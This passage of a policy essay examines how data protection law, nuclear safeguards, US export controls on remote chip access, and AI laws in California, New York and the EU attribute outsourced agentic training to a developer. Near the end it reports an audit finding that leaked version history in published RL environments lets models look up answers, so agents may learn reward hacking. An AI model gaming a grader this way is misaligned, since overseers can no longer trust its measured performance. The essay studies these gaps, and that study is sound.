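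A Lithuanian case is even closer to commissioned training. In 2020 the country's public health centre asked a company to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. Its staff discussed with the company which questions the app should ask, but the centre never completed the purchase. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that, although the centre had processed no data itself, it could still be a controller if it had taken part in deciding the purposes and means of the processing.

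Under the GDPR, a processor that decides its own purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. By the same logic, if a vendor used a developer's tasks to train a second model for its own business, the vendor would be responsible for that training.

A law can combine this approach with a control test. California's privacy law, as Laster describes it, applies to a business that determines the purposes and means of processing, then extends to the wider corporate group through ownership of more than 50% of a class of voting shares, control over the election of most directors, or a "controlling influence" over management. The EU's AI Act defines a provider to include a company that has someone else develop a model for it.

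### Who paid for it, and on whose behalf?

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem after discovering in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. Existing agreements concentrated on nuclear material, but a state can do a lot of useful weapons research before it has any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore negotiated an additional agreement under which states declare more of their activities, including some research that uses no nuclear material.

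Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to declare research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as work on enriching uranium, if the work is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" that state. Any one of these connections is enough, wherever the work takes place, so a state must declare such research even if it hires a private laboratory abroad to do it.

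Private research with no such connection to the state was more controversial. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, describe a choice between a much weaker protocol and a large expansion of national laws over private companies. The negotiators compromised by requiring a state to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information about private work on enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of nuclear waste within its territory. The protocol excludes theoretical and basic scientific research.

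States can also apply the wording more narrowly. The British version (UK government, 2024) has the same list of connections but applies it only to research with some relevance to a state without nuclear weapons. That makes sense for Britain, which has nuclear weapons.

A legislature could adapt the wording to AI training by replacing "the state" with "the declaring company". It would then cover a subsidiary, a vendor or a university laboratory working on the company's behalf, and nobody would have to calculate shareholdings.

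### The same contract under each test

None of these laws was written for training declarations, so the results for the developer and its independent vendor are partly by analogy.

| Test | Does it reach the developer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, the default | No | The vendor ran the training |
| Rule 405 control | Probably not | The contract gives the developer power over one project, not over the vendor's management and policies |
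| Piercing the corporate veil | No | The developer owns no part of the vendor |
| Running the operation, as in Bestfoods | Possibly | The developer's graders score every attempt, but the vendor manages the run |
| Duty of care, as in Vedanta | Possibly, if the model harms someone | Supplying graders is a form of intervention, but the developer isn't a parent |
| Employment or agency | Probably not | The developer specifies the result and the vendor decides how to achieve it |
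| Non-delegable duty | Only if a law creates one | The developer could not then blame the vendor for an incomplete declaration |
| Data protection controller | Yes | The developer decides what the training is for and chooses its essential means |
| Additional Protocol | Yes | The developer pays for the training, and the vendor does it on the developer's behalf |

The Bestfoods result is the least certain. A customer that orders 10,000 bolts of a certain size doesn't operate the bolt factory, but a grader does more than describe the finished product, because its scores help determine every change to the weights during training. A specification that the developer handed over before the run and never revised would probably still not be enough. If the developer's researchers read trajectories every week and told the vendor to change the graders, that would be quite similar to what Williams did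 for CPC.

The controller test and the Additional Protocol apply to the developer because they concern a particular piece of work. This is also an advantage over ownership and Rule 405, which link whole companies. Under the first two, the vendor's training for other customers would not count as the developer's, and the developer would not need to know about it.

Neither test covers a vendor that trains an agent with its own money, for its own purposes, and later sells the successful trajectories to anyone. The buyer did not choose the purpose of that reinforcement learning, and paying for a finished product isn't the same as funding the work. The vendor's run would therefore not count as the buyer's training, although the buyer's own fine-tuning would. Companies could try to exploit this by replacing a contract for training with an informal promise to buy the results. The phrase "on behalf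 of" might still cover such a deal if an authority could prove that the promise existed.

"Funded" can also cover too much. A developer that gives a university free computing time may not know what the researchers will train. The protocol's exclusion for basic research would remove some of these cases, but much academic work on agents is too practical to qualify.

### Can a company know in advance?

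A developer has to decide before training starts whether its vendor must keep logs, so it can't wait for a court to weigh all the circumstances. Broad control tests often don't give it a definite answer. Laster quotes a lawyer who wrote in 1966 that years of rulings on securities law had produced "no mathematical standard, no slide rule computation". According to Laster, securities lawyers accepted this and made their own judgements, but the uncertainty can last for years. In the Bestfoods litigation, the government sued in 1989, the trial on liability took 15 days in 1991, and seven years later the Supreme Court still couldn't say whether CPC had operated the plant.

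In 2025 Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, narrowed its definition of a controlling shareholder. After two decisions involving Elon Musk, critics had argued that the state's judges had become too willing to find that a minority shareholder controlled a company. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor a right to choose most of the directors now needs at least a third of the voting power to count as a controlling shareholder. An ordinary training contract gives a developer none of these powers, however closely it specifies the work.

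Laster replies that flexible tests are the older and more common approach in American law. He is not neutral, since he is a Delaware judge who wrote some of the decisions that applied them, but he usefully distinguishes laws by their purpose. Tax law lets companies file a joint return only if they meet an 80% ownership test, and a fixed number suits that law because it aims to limit who can claim a benefit. Securities and banking laws use flexible tests because those laws are meant to cover the people who actually hold power. A declaration law would have a similar aim, and a fixed ownership threshold would let a developer avoid the law by putting its instructions in a contract with a company it doesn't own.

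Regulators can also make a flexible test easier to apply by adding presumptions. A Federal Reserve rule reproduced by Justia (2020) explains that American banking law has three tests for control: holding 25% of any class of voting shares, controlling the election of most directors, and having a "controlling influence". The first two are fairly clear, but the third is vague, so the Federal Reserve has added presumptions to help apply it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), certain management contracts create a presumption of control, which the company can try to disprove.

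The rules on foreign investment define control broadly, covering power "whether or not exercised" in eCFR's *Control*. But a companion rule, FindLaw's *Control*, reduces guesswork by referring to worked examples and to a list of ordinary protections for minority shareholders that do not amount to control. An AI regulator could publish similar examples for common vendor contracts, including one where the developer supplies graders and one where it only buys finished tasks.

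Securities law has another option for doubtful cases. Under FindLaw's *Disclaimer of control*, a company can deny that it controls another, or that another controls it, but it must disclose the facts that might suggest otherwise. A similar rule would work well for training. A developer could declare that a vendor ran a training job independently, disclose that it had supplied the graders, and let the authority decide whether the job counts as the developer's own. The developer could then report honestly even if it wrongly predicted the decision.

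How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the consequences of attribution. As an operator, CPC could have owed a share of a bill for tens of millions of dollars. The Additional Protocol's broad wording causes less difficulty because a state need only provide a general description of the research and its location, with yearly updates. If attribution only added an entry to a declaration, a developer in doubt could include the vendor's run and accept some paperwork and some worry about trade secrets. The developer would need a much clearer answer under a scheme like Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, where adding a vendor's computing to its own could push a legal training run above the level at which training is prohibited.

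## What do export controls ask of cloud providers and data vendors?

The company that releases a model would have to make the training declaration, whereas American export controls put duties on suppliers. Since 19 November 2026, the controls have covered foreign data centres that rent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Vendors of environments, tasks and trajectories still face very few restrictions, even when they sell to these companies.

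### Renting chips in a third country

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Singapore or Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had allegedly trained their Qwen and Doubao models partly on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which was legal.

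BIS began asking about remote users in January 2026, when it eased sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its customers so that restricted parties can't use the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended cloud users in China and several other countries, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains.

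The November rule goes much further. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows that they will serve a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power "to or for" certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the bureau's own staff, with writing the rule ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI).

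On a plain reading, the words "to or for" bring commissioned training under the rule even if the developer and the contractor have no ownership link, much as the Additional Protocol covers nuclear research that a laboratory does on a state's behalf. Suppose a Chinese developer hires an independent company in Japan to train its model as an agent, and that company rents the chips. The developer never logs in to the data centre, but the computing is arguably "for" it, and the rule also covers indirect access. BIS has not published an example like this one.

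The parent test covers a different case, in which the customer looks local but has a foreign parent. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Californian customers of Nvidia with Chinese owners. A supplier that checked only their addresses would have missed the Chinese ownership. The remote-access rule covers overseas data centres, so it may not affect chips that such a company uses inside the United States.

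The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### How many chips is that?

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

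1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide up to 757 H100s without a licence. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 334 of them would exceed the threshold.

That still allows a lot of training. An H100 can in theory perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. At 40% of that rate, 757 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would pass the reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty (10²² operations) in about nine hours, and its threshold for banning training (10²⁴) in about 39 days. Reinforcement learning would take longer, because generating attempts uses the chips less efficiently. Fine-tuning on a small set of trajectories would take much less time, and these chips could in theory finish a run like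 LIMI's in under half a minute.

The rule limits how many chips a Chinese company can rent at once. It doesn't limit how long the company can keep them.

#### Splitting the work between data centres

The rule adds together "linked data centres" to stop customers from avoiding the threshold by renting from several places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm advises companies to consider commenting on this provision and on the threshold by 19 January 2027.

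Agentic training may test this definition because it is unusually easy to split between data centres. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s in Japan to update the weights and 500 in Germany to generate attempts. Each data centre provides a TPP of 7,916,000, below the threshold, but together they provide 15,832,000. The two sites would share one workload, exchanging weight changes and trajectories throughout the run, as Cursor and Fireworks did for Composer 2. But if two unrelated companies own the sites, neither balances its load with the other's, and the German operator might not know that the Japanese one exists, so it is hard to call them a unified whole.

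The control is also a little unclear about whether to count several small customers in one data centre together. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as covering computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Two Chinese developers with 400 H100s each would be under the threshold separately and over it together, so a cautious operator would combine their totals.

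### What the supplier has to know

The export regulations define "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more, so an exporter can't protect itself by never asking who rents the machines. This standard is still more lenient than the suspended affiliates rule, under which an exporter could be liable without knowing anything about the customer's owners.

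BIS also expects data centres and exporters to check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This check is broader than the licence test, which depends only on the headquarters and the ultimate parent. A Chinese investor that owns 20% of a cloud customer would presumably not be its ultimate parent, but the data centre should still know about the stake.

The restrictions stay with the chips after the first sale. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later wants to rent half of them to a Chinese developer. The exporter did nothing wrong, because it knew of no such plan. But the data centre now needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand. By treating the new service as a new use of the hardware, BIS can restrict a cloud service while mostly keeping its old position that cloud computing isn't an export.

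Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster points out that the scope of this clause is unclear and considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

### Little interest in what the chips are doing

The licence test is the same whether a company is training an agent, training a weather model or running a finished chatbot for customers. It covers a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s to run a chatbot, but not one that rents 700 to train an autonomous agent.

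The rule's only exception based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. BIS considers them harmless. But recommenders can run on the same chips as agents, so an operator that relies on the exception needs a way to know what its customer is running. For example, a customer could rent 2,000 chips for recommendations and use them at night for reinforcement learning. An operator that doesn't rely on the exception could comply with the rule without ever finding out whether a customer was training anything.

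#### The 2024 reporting proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report any foreign customer whose purchase could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The companies would also have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same.

The reporting duty came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. The identity checks were based on a separate order from Trump's first term, but the department hadn't finalised those either.

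The reports would have linked a customer to a training run, as an authority checking declarations would want, but they would have been rare. At the rate above, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Very little agentic training would have passed that threshold unless the department had also counted the computing used to train the base model.

### American data vendors and Chinese labs

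While BIS was restricting chips, American data companies were selling to Chinese labs fairly freely. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, and ChinaTalk published its own investigation on 11 November. EconoTimes compares the two.

ChinaTalk linked nine companies to this work, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery and Invisible. The work and the evidence differed by company, and the nine may not all have sold environments. The most specific finding is that Mercor apparently sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier seen communications suggesting purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify what Alibaba bought.

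The evidence about Surge AI is weaker. SemiAnalysis, a well-informed firm, believes that Surge's environments played a major role in improving Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. But this is an opinion, and nobody has published an experiment that separates the effect of the environments from everything else the two labs did.

ChinaTalk also considered whether the sales themselves could be dangerous. Environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military uses, but the investigation didn't establish that the reported sales included any. ChinaTalk added that practice at coding alone doesn't necessarily make a model good at attacking computers.

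The $500 million figure is third-hand, so it is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. It would equal about an eighth of the combined annual revenue of Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which is roughly $4 billion. One American vendor earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China, according to a New York Post story cited in Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026). Both numbers may be right if other vendors depend on China much more heavily.

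The vendors have said very little in public. King (2026) reported in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* that Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not respond to the New York Post's request for comment. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, told the newspaper that companies wanting government contracts should stop working for Chinese labs with military ties. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attributed such demands to American anxiety about AI. In October another critical report warned that the data sales endangered national security, according to Christensen (2026) in *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China*.

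None of this seems to have deterred Mercor. The Information reported in late November that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese customers.

### Which parts of a data sale do existing rules cover?

American export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the technical information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A contract for agentic training usually combines software with tasks, data and people's work, and the rules treat these differently.

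| Part of the deal | Do existing American rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| Environment software that the customer downloads | Yes, but ordinary business software rarely needs a licence unless the buyer or the intended use is restricted |
| An environment on the vendor's own server, which the customer's model uses remotely | Usually not, if the customer receives no code, licence key or controlled technology |
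| Tasks, rubrics and trajectories for ordinary office work | Mostly not, because they aren't technical information about a controlled product |
| Technical information about controlled products, such as some weapons or biological equipment | Yes, and it may need a licence |
| Work by American experts and engineers | Only for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence |
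| A model that the vendor has trained and returned | Its weights have no control category of their own |
| Americans' personal data in bulk | Yes, under a Justice Department programme |

Whether a vendor has exported anything can therefore depend on how it delivers the environment. A vendor that sends a Chinese lab a Docker container has exported software, but if it keeps the same container on a server in California and lets the lab's model connect, it probably hasn't, on BIS's long-standing view. The model can practise either way, because it only needs to send actions and receive observations. A vendor might prefer the second method, since it stops the customer from copying the environment.

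This could matter for Z.ai, whose Chinese company, Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. American companies need a licence to send Zhipu even ordinary software. If Surge sold Z.ai environments after that date and delivered them as downloads from the United States, it would have needed a licence. The public evidence doesn't show how Surge delivered any environments or whether it had a licence.

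The rules on people's work are narrow. An American lawyer can write rubrics for Alibaba without a licence. BIS warned in May 2025 that Americans may need a licence to support the training of AI models for Chinese companies if they know the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A vendor that builds spreadsheet tasks will seldom know of such a use.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category, as Morrison Foerster notes. An American vendor that trained a Chinese customer's checkpoint and sent it back would now have to consult more general rules.

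### Dagher's case for controlling training data

Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) that the president could stop most of these sales without waiting for Congress. Dagher reasons that training data has become as important as chips and is harder to replace. By one industry count, four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. They have spent years learning to manage experts and repair faulty environments, while China has few comparable firms. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" there.

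Making good data also takes computing power, because vendors run frontier models to write tasks and judge attempts. Mercor's chief executive has said the company spends more on this computing than on its employees. A Chinese lab that buys finished data from America therefore saves its scarce chips for other work.

The legal basis would be the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. President Biden used it in 2024 to stop sales of Americans' personal data to China, and the Justice Department wrote the detailed rules. Those rules don't cover data unrelated to an individual, so they exclude most environments. Dagher proposes a new executive order and a new rule to fill that gap, and the existing statute may be enough to authorize both.

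The rule would ban direct sales to a list of Chinese AI developers. Before selling to anyone else, the vendor would have to find out who owns the buyer and what the buyer will train with the data, and would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs. The ban would cover environments and expert reasoning that vendors supply to a customer's specification, but anyone could still publish an environment for free.

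#### Would it work?

Dagher expects people to object that data is too easy to move. He answers that a vendor has only a handful of large customers, so it can check them far more easily than a chatbot company can check millions of users. Smuggling would continue, as it does with chips, but it would cost Chinese labs more than an open purchase. This answer is reasonable for commissioned work, because a lab that keeps coming back for new tasks and corrections would find it awkward to work through a front company.

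He also relies on informers. Existing law offers people who report violations a reward of 10% to 30%, paid from a $300 million pool. The vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors, but these workers may not know which lab their work is for, so the informers would more likely be managers or sales staff.

Similarly, a vendor with a duty to establish what its data will train could ask the customer, but it couldn't check the answer without access to the customer's training records. Ownership checks are much more realistic and would at least catch a Singapore subsidiary that buys for its Chinese parent.

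The statute may be a bigger obstacle. It forbids the president to use these emergency powers to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Dagher tries to avoid the exception by regulating a custom service and leaving published information alone. That works fairly well for environments that a vendor builds to order, but less well for the standardised datasets that, according to Forbes, vendors can offer to many buyers. Because those datasets exist before a customer asks for them, a vendor could argue that selling one is like selling a textbook. If a court agreed, Chinese labs could still buy them.

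Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, thinks only a rule will stop the sales, but warns that the government would then have to decide which professional expertise its citizens may sell abroad. It claims that no democracy has drawn such a line. This is an exaggeration, because American engineers already need permission to help foreigners with many kinds of weapons. But applying the same idea to an accountant who writes spreadsheet exercises would be a big step.

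It is also uncertain how much a ban would slow the Chinese labs, since they can buy from domestic vendors, though the quality may be poor. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their version history, which can let a model look up the answer. CMLKevin and Sun want to audit such environments for a living, so they have a reason to stress the problem. If they are right, a ban would hurt the labs at first and might also leave them training more of their agents on tasks that reward cheating.

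Chinese labs could also copy more from American models. Dagher cites research by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which found that Chinese labs already harvest the outputs of American models because China's data industry is weak. He takes this as a sign of how much they need American data. It also suggests that if they could no longer buy environments, they would collect more trajectories through ordinary customer accounts.

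## What do current AI laws say about affiliates and contractors?

The main AI laws regulate the developer, unlike the remote-access rule, which puts duties on whoever supplies the chips. Each law therefore has to define who the developer is. The California and New York definitions start with the company that trained the model, while the European Union's starts with the company that puts it on the market.

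The difference matters when several companies share the work. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Its wholly owned subsidiary uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train the model to write software, and an independent vendor, working to the developer's specification, uses 1 × 10²⁵ to train it to do office work. The developer then releases the model under its own name in California, New York and the EU. Training took 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations in total, and the subsidiary and vendor ran all of the agentic training.

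### California's SB 53

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the example is just over that threshold, but only if everyone's training counts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes in the total the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

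It isn't clear whether those words include training that somebody else applies. On a narrow reading, each company would count the original run plus only its own later work:

- the developer has 8 × 10²⁵ operations;
- the subsidiary has 8 × 10²⁵ + 1.5 × 10²⁵ = 9.5 × 10²⁵;
- the vendor has 8 × 10²⁵ + 1 × 10²⁵ = 9 × 10²⁵.

No company reaches 10²⁶, so the model would escape the law even though its training passed the threshold.

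A court would probably reject this reading. The sentence about later training lists what the total must include, without excluding everything else. One could also say that a company "applies" reinforcement learning when it pays a vendor to do it. And under the statute, courts must interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes. Still, a developer close to the threshold would have a respectable argument for leaving out its vendor's work.

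The definition of the developer has a similar problem. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company that commissions a training run arguably initiates it. But the person must also have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing, and the statute leaves unclear whether a customer "uses" the machines its vendor runs. If a company fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, its version probably counts as a frontier model too, because the total includes the computing used in the original run. But the company may not be a frontier developer, because it used very little computing itself.

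SB 53 defines affiliates about as broadly as American securities law does, but uses the term only to decide which frontier developers count as "large". A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If the developer in the example earned $450 million and its subsidiary earned $80 million, the developer would count as large. The vendor's revenue wouldn't be included, even if the vendor were as big as Mercor. The law has no matching rule that counts a subsidiary's training as its parent's.

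Large developers have to publish a safety framework and report on the risks of using their models internally, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But no frontier developer, large or small, has to explain how it trained a model. The transparency report that accompanies a release covers matters such as the model's supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. A developer could therefore comply without mentioning an environment, a grader or the company that ran the training.

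Handing an unfinished model to a vendor doesn't trigger a report under SB 53, because the law doesn't count it as deployment when a developer gives a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A large developer's safety framework must still cover how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. This requirement would be relevant if a vendor held the weights for three months.

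An older California law, AB 2013, is more useful for tracing bought data. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about the data they used for training, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It also applies to substantial modifications, so a company that fine-tuned an open model on purchased trajectories would have to post documentation too. But the documentation is only a high-level summary, and it covers only data the developer itself used. If a vendor ran the training and returned only the weights, the developer could argue that it never used the vendor's data.

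California may get a chance to fix its definitions, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 in a much-changed form. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity" and announced a deal with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

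The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word. It therefore leaves the same uncertainty about what counts as training that "the developer applies". It also includes affiliates' revenue in the $500 million revenue test.

But New York defines a "person" to include a joint venture or any other "group of persons acting in concert". The developer, its subsidiary and the vendor all worked on one model under a common plan, so a regulator could argue that together they were the frontier developer and had used 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations. The definition is fairly standard legal wording, and legislators may not have had shared training runs in mind when they included it, but it still gives New York a better argument than California has.

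New York also requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a developer has to list everyone with a stake of at least 5% if it or its ultimate parent is privately held, and everyone with at least 50% if the company at the top is publicly traded. It has to file again every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The section doesn't require developers to list their subsidiaries or vendors. If Cursor were a large frontier developer, it would have to name SpaceX as its owner, but SpaceX wouldn't have to name Cursor.

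#### What the legislators took out

An earlier version of the bill, which the New York State Senate printed as S. 6953-A, dealt with outsourcing much more directly. It would have:

- treated a model as a frontier model if somebody made it by distilling one into a smaller model with similar abilities;
- made a company that acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model responsible for it as the developer;
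- required yearly outside audits, which would have examined how the developer ensured that its contractors complied;
- protected contractors and subcontractors who worked on the model's risks if they reported a danger;
- told courts to ignore the legal separation between affiliates that had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability.

The distillation rule lasted longest. It appears in JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, which summarizes the law as Hochul first signed it, but not in the 2026 text. It would have covered only a few of the developers that buy another model's trajectories. In the earlier version, a company counted as a large developer only if it had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models altogether. Fine-tuning on 78 trajectories, as Xiao and colleagues did, costs far too little to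 meet those thresholds.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment replaced this computing test with the revenue test. The change helps a little with outsourcing, because a developer can't reduce its revenue by moving a training run to a vendor. But the revenue test applies only to companies that already count as frontier developers, so whether the law applies at all still depends on computing.

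New York could restore some of what it removed without passing another statute. The office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will run the scheme may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to report who carried out their training would seem to fit, though a developer could challenge it in court as going beyond what the legislature intended.

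### The EU: having a model developed

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model. A company can be a provider if it develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A developer that hired a vendor to do all of the training would therefore still be the provider.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if one company develops a model for another and the customer puts it on the market, the customer is the provider. When a consortium has a model developed, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself can be, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The Commission decides such cases individually. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of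 the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines also treat training after the first run as part of the same model's development, whether the provider does it or someone else does it on the provider's behalf. In the example, this covers both the subsidiary's and the vendor's training, even though the definition of a provider doesn't mention affiliates.

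#### Adding up the computing

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider has to test it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Training the model in the example took ten times the 10²⁵ threshold.

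Outsourcing matters more for a model near the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and a vendor adds 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the vendor's work puts the model over the threshold and the stricter duties apply.

Under recital 111, an introductory passage of the Act, the total includes all computing for activities meant to improve the model before its release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If a developer has a vendor produce trajectories with an AI model, the computing for those trajectories should count. The recital doesn't mention the computing used to train the vendor's model, which Aguirre's proposal would add. A vendor could use a lot of computing to teach its own agent a skill, and only the much smaller amount used to record the agent at work would clearly count towards the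 buyer's total.

#### What the documentation covers

The provider has to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the computing used, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The provider must also describe the type and provenance of the training data and how it obtained, selected, and cleaned or filtered the data.

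This is the closest any of these laws comes to a training declaration. The annex doesn't mention environments or graders, but a grader largely determines what reinforcement learning optimises for, so a complete answer would have to describe the graders even if a vendor wrote them. It is unclear how much detail the AI Office will expect, and a provider might try to satisfy the requirement with a sentence such as "we optimised the model for success at software tasks".

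The rules on bought data are more specific. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a form on which providers state how they obtained the rights to third-party data, unless they have already published this. They also list the models and methods used to generate any synthetic data.

Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission released on 24 July 2025, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* reports. The template has separate sections for private datasets from third parties and for synthetic data generated by the provider or on its behalf. The provider generally doesn't have to name third-party datasets that aren't publicly known, but it must identify any general-purpose models on the market that produced the synthetic data.

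Identical trajectories may therefore belong in different sections of the public summary depending on how the developer bought them. A developer that commissioned them from a vendor that used GPT-5 should name GPT-5 in the summary, but one that bought the same file ready-made could try to list it as an ordinary private dataset and leave GPT-5 out. The gap is small, but a vendor with a large catalogue of ready-made data could easily exploit it.

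#### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that modifies another provider's model and releases the result can become a provider too. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

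CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the new provider's duties cover only its modification, so it can add to the original documentation instead of rewriting it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one normally does too. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties.

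DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that few modifications at the time would have met the test. Agentic training has since produced at least one modification that probably meets it. By Cursor's figure, its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as training the base model did, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 is general enough to count as a general-purpose model and Cursor sells it in the EU, Cursor is its provider and has to document the modification.

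However, Moonshot may not have to document the base model, because the Act exempts open models from the technical documentation requirement under certain conditions, unless they pose systemic risk. If Kimi K2.5 qualifies for the exemption, the AI Office could read about all of Cursor's reinforcement learning but not about the agentic training that Moonshot did first.

The test would also miss a small but effective modification such as *LIMI*. Even the lowest fallback threshold, a third of 10²³ FLOP, is about 4,800 times the compute used for LIMI's fine-tuning.

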